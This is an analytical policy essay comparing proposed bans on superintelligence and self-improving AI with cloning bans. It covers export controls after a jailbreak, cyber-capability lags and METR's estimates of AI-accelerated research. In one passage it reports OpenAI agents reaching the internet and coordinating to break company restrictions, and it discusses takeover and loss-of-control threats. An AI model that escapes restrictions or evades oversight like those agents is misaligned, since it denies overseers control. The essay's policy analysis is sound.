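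Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with officials and trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Neither he nor Anthropic described a standard that another company could use to check its own model in advance.

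Anthropic has since proposed such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it requires and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion.

| Restriction | Who decided | On what test | For how long |
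|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Its own assessment of the model's hacking ability | No general release; Mythos 5 also went only to chosen partners in June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Unpublished; a report of one jailbreak prompted it | 18 days, or 14 for some American users of Mythos 5 |
| GLM-5.3 weights, August 2026 | Z.ai | Its own assessment of the model's hacking ability | Two weeks |
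| GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | OpenAI | The "Critical" threshold in its own policy | Open-ended, with more access for approved customers |

The June order did not permanently limit what Anthropic could sell. A later version of the model, Fable 5.2, is on general sale at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

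### How much time a restriction buys

In practice, a restriction on one company lasts until someone else offers the same ability without restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long this takes for hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

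An open model can complete a task for the first time before its average score catches up with those of closed models. Mythos Preview, a closed model, completed The Last Ones in April, and Kimi K3 did so in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. An unreliable version of the ability therefore reached the public about three months after the first closed model had it, and a reliable version will take longer.

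A company that builds a model with a new hacking ability might give it only to defenders. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, criminals who cannot train their own models must wait that long, unless a rival company sells the ability sooner. The restriction affects foreign governments with strong AI laboratories much less, because they can build such models themselves. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported an estimate by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios during the June suspension that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at the Americans for cutting each other off.

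Defenders get less than four to seven months, because they have to find flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them. If finding flaws and writing patches takes two months, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the patch in each month after that, the share still exposed when the open model arrives is (1/2)ⁿ⁻², where *n* is the lag in months. A four-month lag leaves 25 per cent exposed, and a seven-month lag leaves 3 per cent. If only a third of the remaining computers install the patch each month, the figures rise to 44 and 13 per cent. Exposure therefore depends heavily on both the length of the lag and how quickly people install patches.

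Installing patches may be harder than finding flaws. A restricted model that finds thousands of flaws doesn't protect a hospital that has nobody to install the updates. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". Lambert took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, but he expected the number of new flaws to keep rising for a long time.

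Defenders with access to Mythos 5 lost 14 to 18 days of this time because of the June order, and 18 days is 9 to 15 per cent of a four-to-seven-month window. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone could already find the flaws in the Amazon report with another model, so for those flaws the order gained no time.

These estimates can be tested against Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. On AISI's figures, an open-weight model might match it between January and April 2027. That forecast assumes steady progress, but Epoch AI warns that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol broke with the earlier trend, so nobody knows how soon open models will reproduce those jumps.

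A comparison by the testing company Vals suggests that downloadable models will match restricted ones sooner on some tasks. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated networks, against 81 per cent for the best model in OpenAI's restricted programme, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Each attack cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model. However, the models were following instructions for multi-stage attacks, which is probably easier than finding a way into a network like Zero Energy without instructions.

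### Developers as clinics

An AI developer that keeps its model's weights private can enforce restrictions better than a fertility clinic can. He Jiankui's clinic did not know what it was implanting, but Anthropic can check each request, close an account and change the safeguards for all its users on the same day. Very few companies can train a leading model, so a regulator can identify them all. The checks can still fail when a user gives a false identity or an innocent-sounding reason, and Amazon's researchers found a gap in the safeguards within days.

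Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, as AISI points out, and theft could do the same. The closest equivalent in cloning would be a clinic that could copy itself, including its staff, and give the copies away. Capron feared that cloned embryos would leak, but each embryo could have produced at most one birth, or occasionally twins.

Running a very large model still takes expensive equipment. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as 20 of the high-end chips that O'Brien and colleagues used for their attacks. Most people would have to rent access from a company that hosts the model, and a government could require that company to monitor its customers. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's licence obliges some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement but does not require one for internal use. Criminals would ignore a licence, and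 could choose a smaller model or a host in a country that doesn't require monitoring.

Governments could instead forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a stated threshold. The leading open-weight models in AISI's tests come from Chinese companies, so an American or European rule would not reach those companies unless China adopted one too. Such a rule would also deprive honest users of substantial benefits. Hospitals and companies can run an open model without sending data to anyone, researchers can study how it works, and no supplier can withdraw it.

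The case for accepting that trade-off is stronger in biology than in hacking. Hardly anyone wants a biological weapon, nearly everyone finds the idea repugnant, and a single attack could kill a vast number of people. Demand for hacking is high among criminals and governments, but most individual attacks do limited and repairable damage. Even with a model's help, a would-be bioterrorist needs a laboratory, biological materials and practical skill, so suppliers and laboratory staff have a chance to stop him. A hacker with a downloaded model may need only a computer and an internet connection.

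## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra determined who could use a finished model but left the companies free to build a stronger one. Campaigners against superintelligence want governments to prohibit its development, because they fear that a system better than people at nearly everything could escape its makers' control regardless of which customers had access. So far they have produced a public statement, a draft treaty and a bill in the US Congress.

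### The statement and its two conditions

When Tegmark compared AI with cloning, he was defending a statement that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports the project. Tegmark later debated the statement with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The signatories include some of the scientists who invented the methods behind current AI and the head of the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

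These conditions closely resemble those Lo's group set for ending a cloning ban. They also have the same weakness, because nobody can fully show that something is safe without making it. Ball argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence, in a confined setting, to learn whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that work, and he feared the group would become a monopoly, perhaps a cartel of governments.

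Campaigners can reply that researchers should first learn to control weaker systems, much as biologists test cloning methods on monkeys. But some supporters of a ban think the hardest problems will appear only in very capable systems, when a failure might be irreversible. If they are right, experiments on weak systems could never fully satisfy the first condition, and a temporary ban might last indefinitely.

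### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a prohibition might work between countries. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and other states would join over time. Members would use sanctions, visa bans and limits on chip exports to press countries that refused to join, and would disrupt a forbidden project if they had to.

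The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run;
- below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

These limits would have made some existing models illegal to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using both models. The limits are low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, and setting them too high could be catastrophic.

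A limit on computation would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, so the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. These restrictions would reach much further than any cloning law, although Scher and colleagues describe them as narrowly targeted. Cloning requires eggs and a laboratory, whereas a programmer can test a better training method on a few rented chips, and much of the research that makes models more capable also makes ordinary products cheaper.

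Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's lead in the field, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, create some openings for authoritarian control, and hurt industry and financial markets. They believe it would work if governments adopted it today, though later advances might weaken it. They also accept that governments lack the political will to adopt it, and suggest approaching it in stages.

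### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026, relying on recent accidents to make their case. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out tasks on their own) reached the internet in July, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The release adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to honour the promise. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused part of its training for two weeks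 in August.

Senate bill S. 5493 and its House companion, H.R. 10538, followed later that month. They would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, and pause work on advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure officials would adjust every year. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already released.

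Once the pause ended, developers would need the department's approval to build and deploy these models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their permission to operate and forfeit their assets. The sponsors compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

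Both bills were still in committee after the midterm elections in November. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers and that Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the party to take up the ban and the pause on its first day in control. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors have to reintroduce theirs. Sanders intends to do so in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democratic control makes a hearing and a vote much more likely, but President Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

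Trump has given no sign that he would sign the Sanders and Casar bill. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. Casar has since also suggested a shorter bill aimed only at self-improving AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

### Defining the offence, or requiring a licence

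Ball's main objection in the debate was that a ban must define superintelligence in a statute, and any workable definition would also cover things people want. He described a future system that solves the great open problems in mathematics, speeds up several sciences, and writes code and argues law better than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous. He said that in practice regulators would end up choosing a model number, for example tolerating GPT-6 but forbidding GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening.

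Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. A government could set safety standards and make companies prove that they meet them, as drug makers do. Makers of more dangerous classes of system would have to prove more, and developers of the most powerful systems would have to show that they could control them. He expected that nobody could yet do this for superintelligence, so the race to build it would stop while work on medical tools and self-driving cars continued.

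Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that stop limbs from growing would not have stopped a later drug that damaged the kidneys, so regulators ask companies to test for side effects of every kind. Tegmark said thalidomide harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 worldwide. Very few were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. The true history supports his argument better, since Kelsey did not have to foresee the birth defects to prevent them.

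Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed. Britain's cloning law, with its "permitted embryo", works similarly. Under a licensing system, prosecutors could also simply check whether the company had a licence.

Under a licensing scheme, the difficulty falls to the officials who grant the licence. Ball said that aviation regulators check many specific claims, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. He did not know what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark cited nuclear reactors, whose designers must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. But reactor engineers can build that estimate from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have no comparable data on how often a system smarter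 than its makers would disobey them. Until they do, requiring such proof for a licence is effectively a ban.

Ball also feared that an agency with such broad powers would go beyond preventing catastrophes. Workers and companies threatened by AI could press it to refuse models that eliminate jobs. He argued that rules outlast the assumptions behind them, citing the FDA, which still expects trials on large groups of similar patients when many cancers need treatments tailored to one person. His alternative was to let companies release products and let courts punish negligence and develop standards from experience. He conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases, because a company that caused a pandemic could never pay for the damage, and that governments have a role there.

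He preferred to act at physical bottlenecks, such as the firms that make DNA to order, which can check orders for parts of a dangerous virus. This approach suits biological weapons because an attacker needs materials, but it would do much less against a system that causes harm through computers. Tegmark's licence has a gap too if officials check a model only before its sale, because OpenAI's agents broke out in July during the company's internal work. The American bill also covers internal use.

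Terminology further complicates these proposals. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* describes an order Trump issued on 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term covers any machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined goals, which would include spam filters. Officials must also propose a legal definition. If Congress adopted that definition and passed Sanders's bill, federal law would promote "super intelligence" while threatening people who make "artificial superintelligence" with prison.

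### The bill applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That makes Astra a useful test of the bill's wording.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar published with their announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Any true AGI would meet that test by definition, so Astra would arguably have been illegal on its first day. By 23 September the sponsors had changed the wording. In the version reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance "across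 most domains", rather than just match it, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

A court would still have to decide which humans to compare an AI system with. A model that answers questions about law, medicine and mathematics better than an average adult would probably qualify already, but the answer is much less clear if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field. The October 2025 statement avoids this ambiguity by referring to AI that can significantly outperform all humans. The court would also need a list of domains. Tegmark mentioned a definition he helped write, which divides human ability into parts and scores a system on each. It put GPT-4 at 27 per cent of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. A law could adopt such a score, but legislators would be trusting whoever chose the tests and weights.

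The bill's six precursor traits cover Astra far more easily. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of the six. OpenAI rated Astra at the highest level of its own scale for hacking ability, and in AISI's test the model took over the simulated Zero Energy network. OpenAI could reply that the public version does not show the trait because it refuses advanced hacking requests, but the bill also covers use inside the company, where the safeguards can be off.

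| Provision | Test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence, 3 September summary | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Covered, if Brockman is right |
| Ban on superintelligence, 23 September summary | Exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Disputable |
| Ban on precursor traits | Shows any one of six traits | Almost certainly covered, because of its hacking ability |
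| Pause on advanced AI | Trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly covered, but already released |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, is estimated to have taken 10²⁵ operations to train, which suggests that Astra is above the pause threshold. The pause would not take Astra off the market, because OpenAI had already released it, but the company could no longer modify it, which might block repairs. A developer that found its model helping attackers could add a separate small classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but might not be able to retrain the model to refuse.

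Reason concludes that the bill would criminalise current AI because of what future AI might do, and it is right about how far the bill reaches. The sponsors apparently intended this. They said that current models can already hack computers and automate research, called the situation unacceptable and, in Casar's words, wanted to "immediately halt" such abilities. Like Capron, they would ban the earlier step because they do not trust a ban on the last one. However, how much the bill would prohibit now is not clear from its title. Ball predicted that a ban would set its limit at GPT-7, but this one would set it at GPT-6 or sooner.

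The ban on possession may be the harshest part. An American security researcher who downloaded an open-weight model that can hack would possess a precursor system, even if the model took too little training to fall under the pause. Britain's offence of possessing a generator for child abuse images is similar in form, but hardly anyone has an honest reason to own one. Companies could keep their products legal by removing a dangerous ability under the new department's supervision. But removing the ability to hack may be impossible without ruining the product, since hacking depends on general programming skill.

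### Chips and data centres

According to Scher and colleagues, a developer of superintelligence would need thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. The world has thousands of fertility clinics but no more than a handful of factories that can make such chips, so at present the factories are a better place to enforce a ban on superintelligence than the clinics are to enforce a ban on cloning.

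Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. The coalition would track every new chip from the factory. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

A rough calculation shows why 16 is a sensible number. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 chips would reach the monitored level of 10²² operations in about a week and the forbidden level of 10²⁴ in about two years. Reaching 10²⁴ in 100 days would take about 116 chips, which would cost some $3.6 million at the same price. They would draw perhaps 150 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets use, so they could not be detected from electricity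 bills. Reaching the American bill's limit of 10²⁵ in the same time would take ten times as many chips, or about $36 million worth. Hundreds of companies could afford that, so a pause at this level could not rely on watching a few famous firms.

Better training methods would weaken these limits. At the rate of improvement that Barnett cited for computer vision, American officials would have to cut their threshold by about 60 per cent a year to keep forbidding the same models. After five years, the 16 chips that anyone could legally own would need about a week to train a model that is at the treaty's upper limit today. The restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, so the controls on chips, the treaty's strongest enforcement point, depend in the long run on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to enforce.

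Inspectors would also have to see what the chips were doing, because the treaty allows people to run existing models. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access at first, and hope to build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips later. Reinforcement learning makes monitoring harder. In this kind of training, which Ball credits with the sudden improvement in models' reasoning since 2024, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Most of the work is running the model, so from outside the training can look much like serving customers.

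### Company money and national rivalry

Demand for human clones was small, but the sponsors of the American bill say that AI companies are investing "hundreds of billions of dollars". Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI. TechRadar points out that these companies' valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs. A ban would therefore reduce the value of their shares, and the shareholders, who include many pension savers, would have a reason to oppose it.

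Most of the AI companies' customers want a better assistant, not a superintelligence. Tegmark emphasized this distinction, arguing that development can branch. Companies could build controllable tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and leave the general system alone until someone knows how to control it. If the branches are separate, a ban would cost companies far less than their spending suggests. But the leading companies currently earn money from general models, and each larger training run both improves the product and brings them closer to the system a ban would prohibit, so stopping at a chosen point would also mean giving up the next product.

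State rivalry adds to the demand. Ball called AI development a national security priority and thought America would lose a great deal by slowing down while others did not. Scher and colleagues, who support a ban, largely accept this. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore insist on a worldwide agreement. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sanders also thinks avoiding the most dangerous AI requires cooperation with China, which he compares to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons.

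Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy missiles that both sides could count and whose effects both understood. Governments that think superintelligence would obey whoever built it have a strong reason to race, while governments that think nobody could control it gain nothing by winning, for the reason Grace gave. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September, and Reuters reported that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on it. A dialogue might eventually bring their beliefs closer together, but it does not limit what either country may build.

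### What the public objects to

Tegmark said in the debate that 95 per cent of Americans in a new poll did not want a race to superintelligence. He did not give the question, so the number is hard to interpret. Somebody who rejects a race may favour a permanent ban, licensing or a slower pace. The remaining 5 per cent is close to the 4 per cent of Americans who wanted no ban on human cloning in January 2003, but Gallup had asked respondents to choose between specific laws, so its result shows what each group wanted.

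People worry about AI for many reasons. In a poll by the Associated Press, NORC and the University of Chicago, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Landes cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the November elections, and says about 33 restrictive measures passed. Those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Their votes could slow data-centre construction and therefore AI training, but they are not evidence of a taboo on superintelligence.

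People also oppose cloning and superintelligence for different reasons. Gallup's respondents call cloning people morally wrong, and most would probably still say so if it were safe. Critics of superintelligence mainly fear losing control, and the October statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public were satisfied. In Herzog and Parson's terms, the statement proposes a risk-management moratorium. Ordinary experience may weaken the fear of losing control. Millions of people use chatbots for letters and homework without coming to harm, and each new model looks like a slightly better version of the last. Nobody became used to human clones this way, because there were none. Trump's change of name could also make polls harder to interpret, since people asked about banning "super intelligence" may think of the chatbot on their phone.

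Some of the people able to build superintelligence also fear it. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is an unusual level of alarm within a profession, but it is still a minority, whereas almost every biologist opposed cloning a person. Engineers who leave AI companies also give up very large salaries and can be replaced by others willing to do the work, whereas biologists lost nothing by refusing to help a cloner.

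### The price of a breach and the price of waiting

The best argument for a ban is that a single failure could be irreversible. Tegmark accepts that societies learned to use fire and cars safely by making mistakes, but he thinks some technologies are too powerful for this. He notes that nobody is allowed to research plutonium at home just because they promise to be careful. He says even the worst nuclear war would leave about 3 million Americans alive, while a superintelligence that took over might leave nobody alive. He would rather wait 20 years for a safe superintelligence than get an unsafe one in three. A ban would not have to be perfect to be useful, because each year without a breach gives researchers more time to learn how to control such systems.

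The best argument against a prohibition is that delay also causes deaths, and that the danger is much less certain than the benefits. Ball could describe step by step how a model might help someone make a virus, but he had not seen a comparable account of how AI would cause human extinction. When the host asked him for the probability of disaster, he said 0.01 per cent, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 per cent.

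The gap between those figures explains most of the disagreement. Suppose that a controlled superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about one in six of all deaths, and that a ban would remove all risk of extinction. A 10 per cent risk to 8 billion people is equivalent to 800 million deaths, so a ban would be worth up to 80 years of delay. At Ball's 0.01 per cent, the equivalent is 800,000 deaths, and a ban would be worth only about a month of delay. Counting future generations would greatly strengthen the case for a ban, since extinction would prevent them from existing. Expecting fewer medical benefits, or expecting controllable tools to deliver most of them, as Tegmark does, would also strengthen it.

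By the same calculation, the number of deaths from delay depends on how a ban ends. The October statement would allow superintelligence once its conditions were met, and the total would then stop growing. Sanders's ban would be permanent, so the total would rise every year unless Congress repealed it. If America stopped alone and a Chinese company built a superintelligence six months later, the delay would lead to 5 million deaths on these assumptions without removing the danger. A ban by America alone would make sense only if safety researchers achieved a great deal in those six months, or if it persuaded China to stop as well.

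## Proposals to prohibit self-improving AI

Casar's shorter bill would leave superintelligence undefined and ban recursive self-improvement, the research process that many people expect to produce it. In this process, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Of all the development bans, this one looks most like a ban on implanting cloned embryos, because it prohibits one step and leaves the rest of the technology legal. But implantation happens on a particular day, whereas AI companies have handed research work to their models gradually.

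### Khanna's bill and Casar's "skinny bill"

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, called for a ban on self-improving AI in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI was rapidly improving itself. Khanna thought a ban was the "most obvious" thing to do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Later that month he gave CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act, a bill he planned to introduce.

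Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, described a summary of the bill but had not seen the bill itself. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Once the safeguards were in place, the ban would in effect become a licensing system, because the agency could still refuse approval.

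The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and auditors inside every leading laboratory would report to it. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches or activity logs would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. These offences are much easier to prove than self-improvement, because an inspector can compare a shutdown control or a log with the approved version.

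On television, Khanna explained self-improvement more fully than in the summary. He called it "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings" and said that nobody could build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. On that definition, his ban would not stop anything companies do today, much as China's definition of autonomous weapons would barely restrict armies. He argued that governments should act before companies can build such AI.

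On 6 November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", using the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement. The day before, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Casar then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Reason reported. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The closest it comes to a definition is the first of its six forbidden traits, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

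A short bill is appealing partly because of the vote count. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat voted for a ban and every member took part, overriding a veto by President Trump would still take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A milder bill may come first. Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require companies to disclose self-improvement and submit to audits of it.

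### From coding assistant to unaided researcher

A model can help build its successor by writing training code, running small experiments and suggesting changes to the training method. If the successor is better at research, it can do the same work faster on the next model. Each round also tends to be harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, it arrives in about 87 per cent of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes 1.7 times as much work, each round lasts about 13 per cent longer, and progress slows down despite the help from AI.

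The process has stages, and the proposed rules would apply at different ones.

| Stage | What people still do | Which rule would apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests code | Copy it, run it and check it | Probably none |
| AI writes and runs code | Set the task and review the result | Arguably the "greatly accelerate" trait |
| AI leads a research project | Choose the project and supervise | The "automate" trait |
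| AI makes major advances in training methods by itself | Set priorities and decide when to train | The "automate" trait, and perhaps Khanna's bill |
| AI designs and trains its successor | Nothing essential | Both bills, and Khanna's spoken definition |

Anthropic was at the first stage until 2025, when its model Claude began to run code as well as suggest it. Anthropic says that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

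The law would be hardest to apply between the third stage and the last. Developers have automated some research for years, using software to tune training settings. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) argues that METR's findings make it more urgent for regulators to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic defined leading, supplied the data and used its own models for the ratings, so nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures.

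The index also gives little information about speed. If it measured shares of working time, and Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent.

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A few months of rapid growth are a poor basis for such a forecast, because companies probably automate the easiest work first.

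### What METR found

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use, and the test scores of unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

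The result depends on the method, as other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Most of the METR staff involved settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

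METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace did double, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging their own speed. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. But the two figures can both be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast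 at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the overall pace would double. Even infinite speed at that 55 per cent would raise the pace only to 2.2 times, so further acceleration would depend on AI taking over the remaining work.

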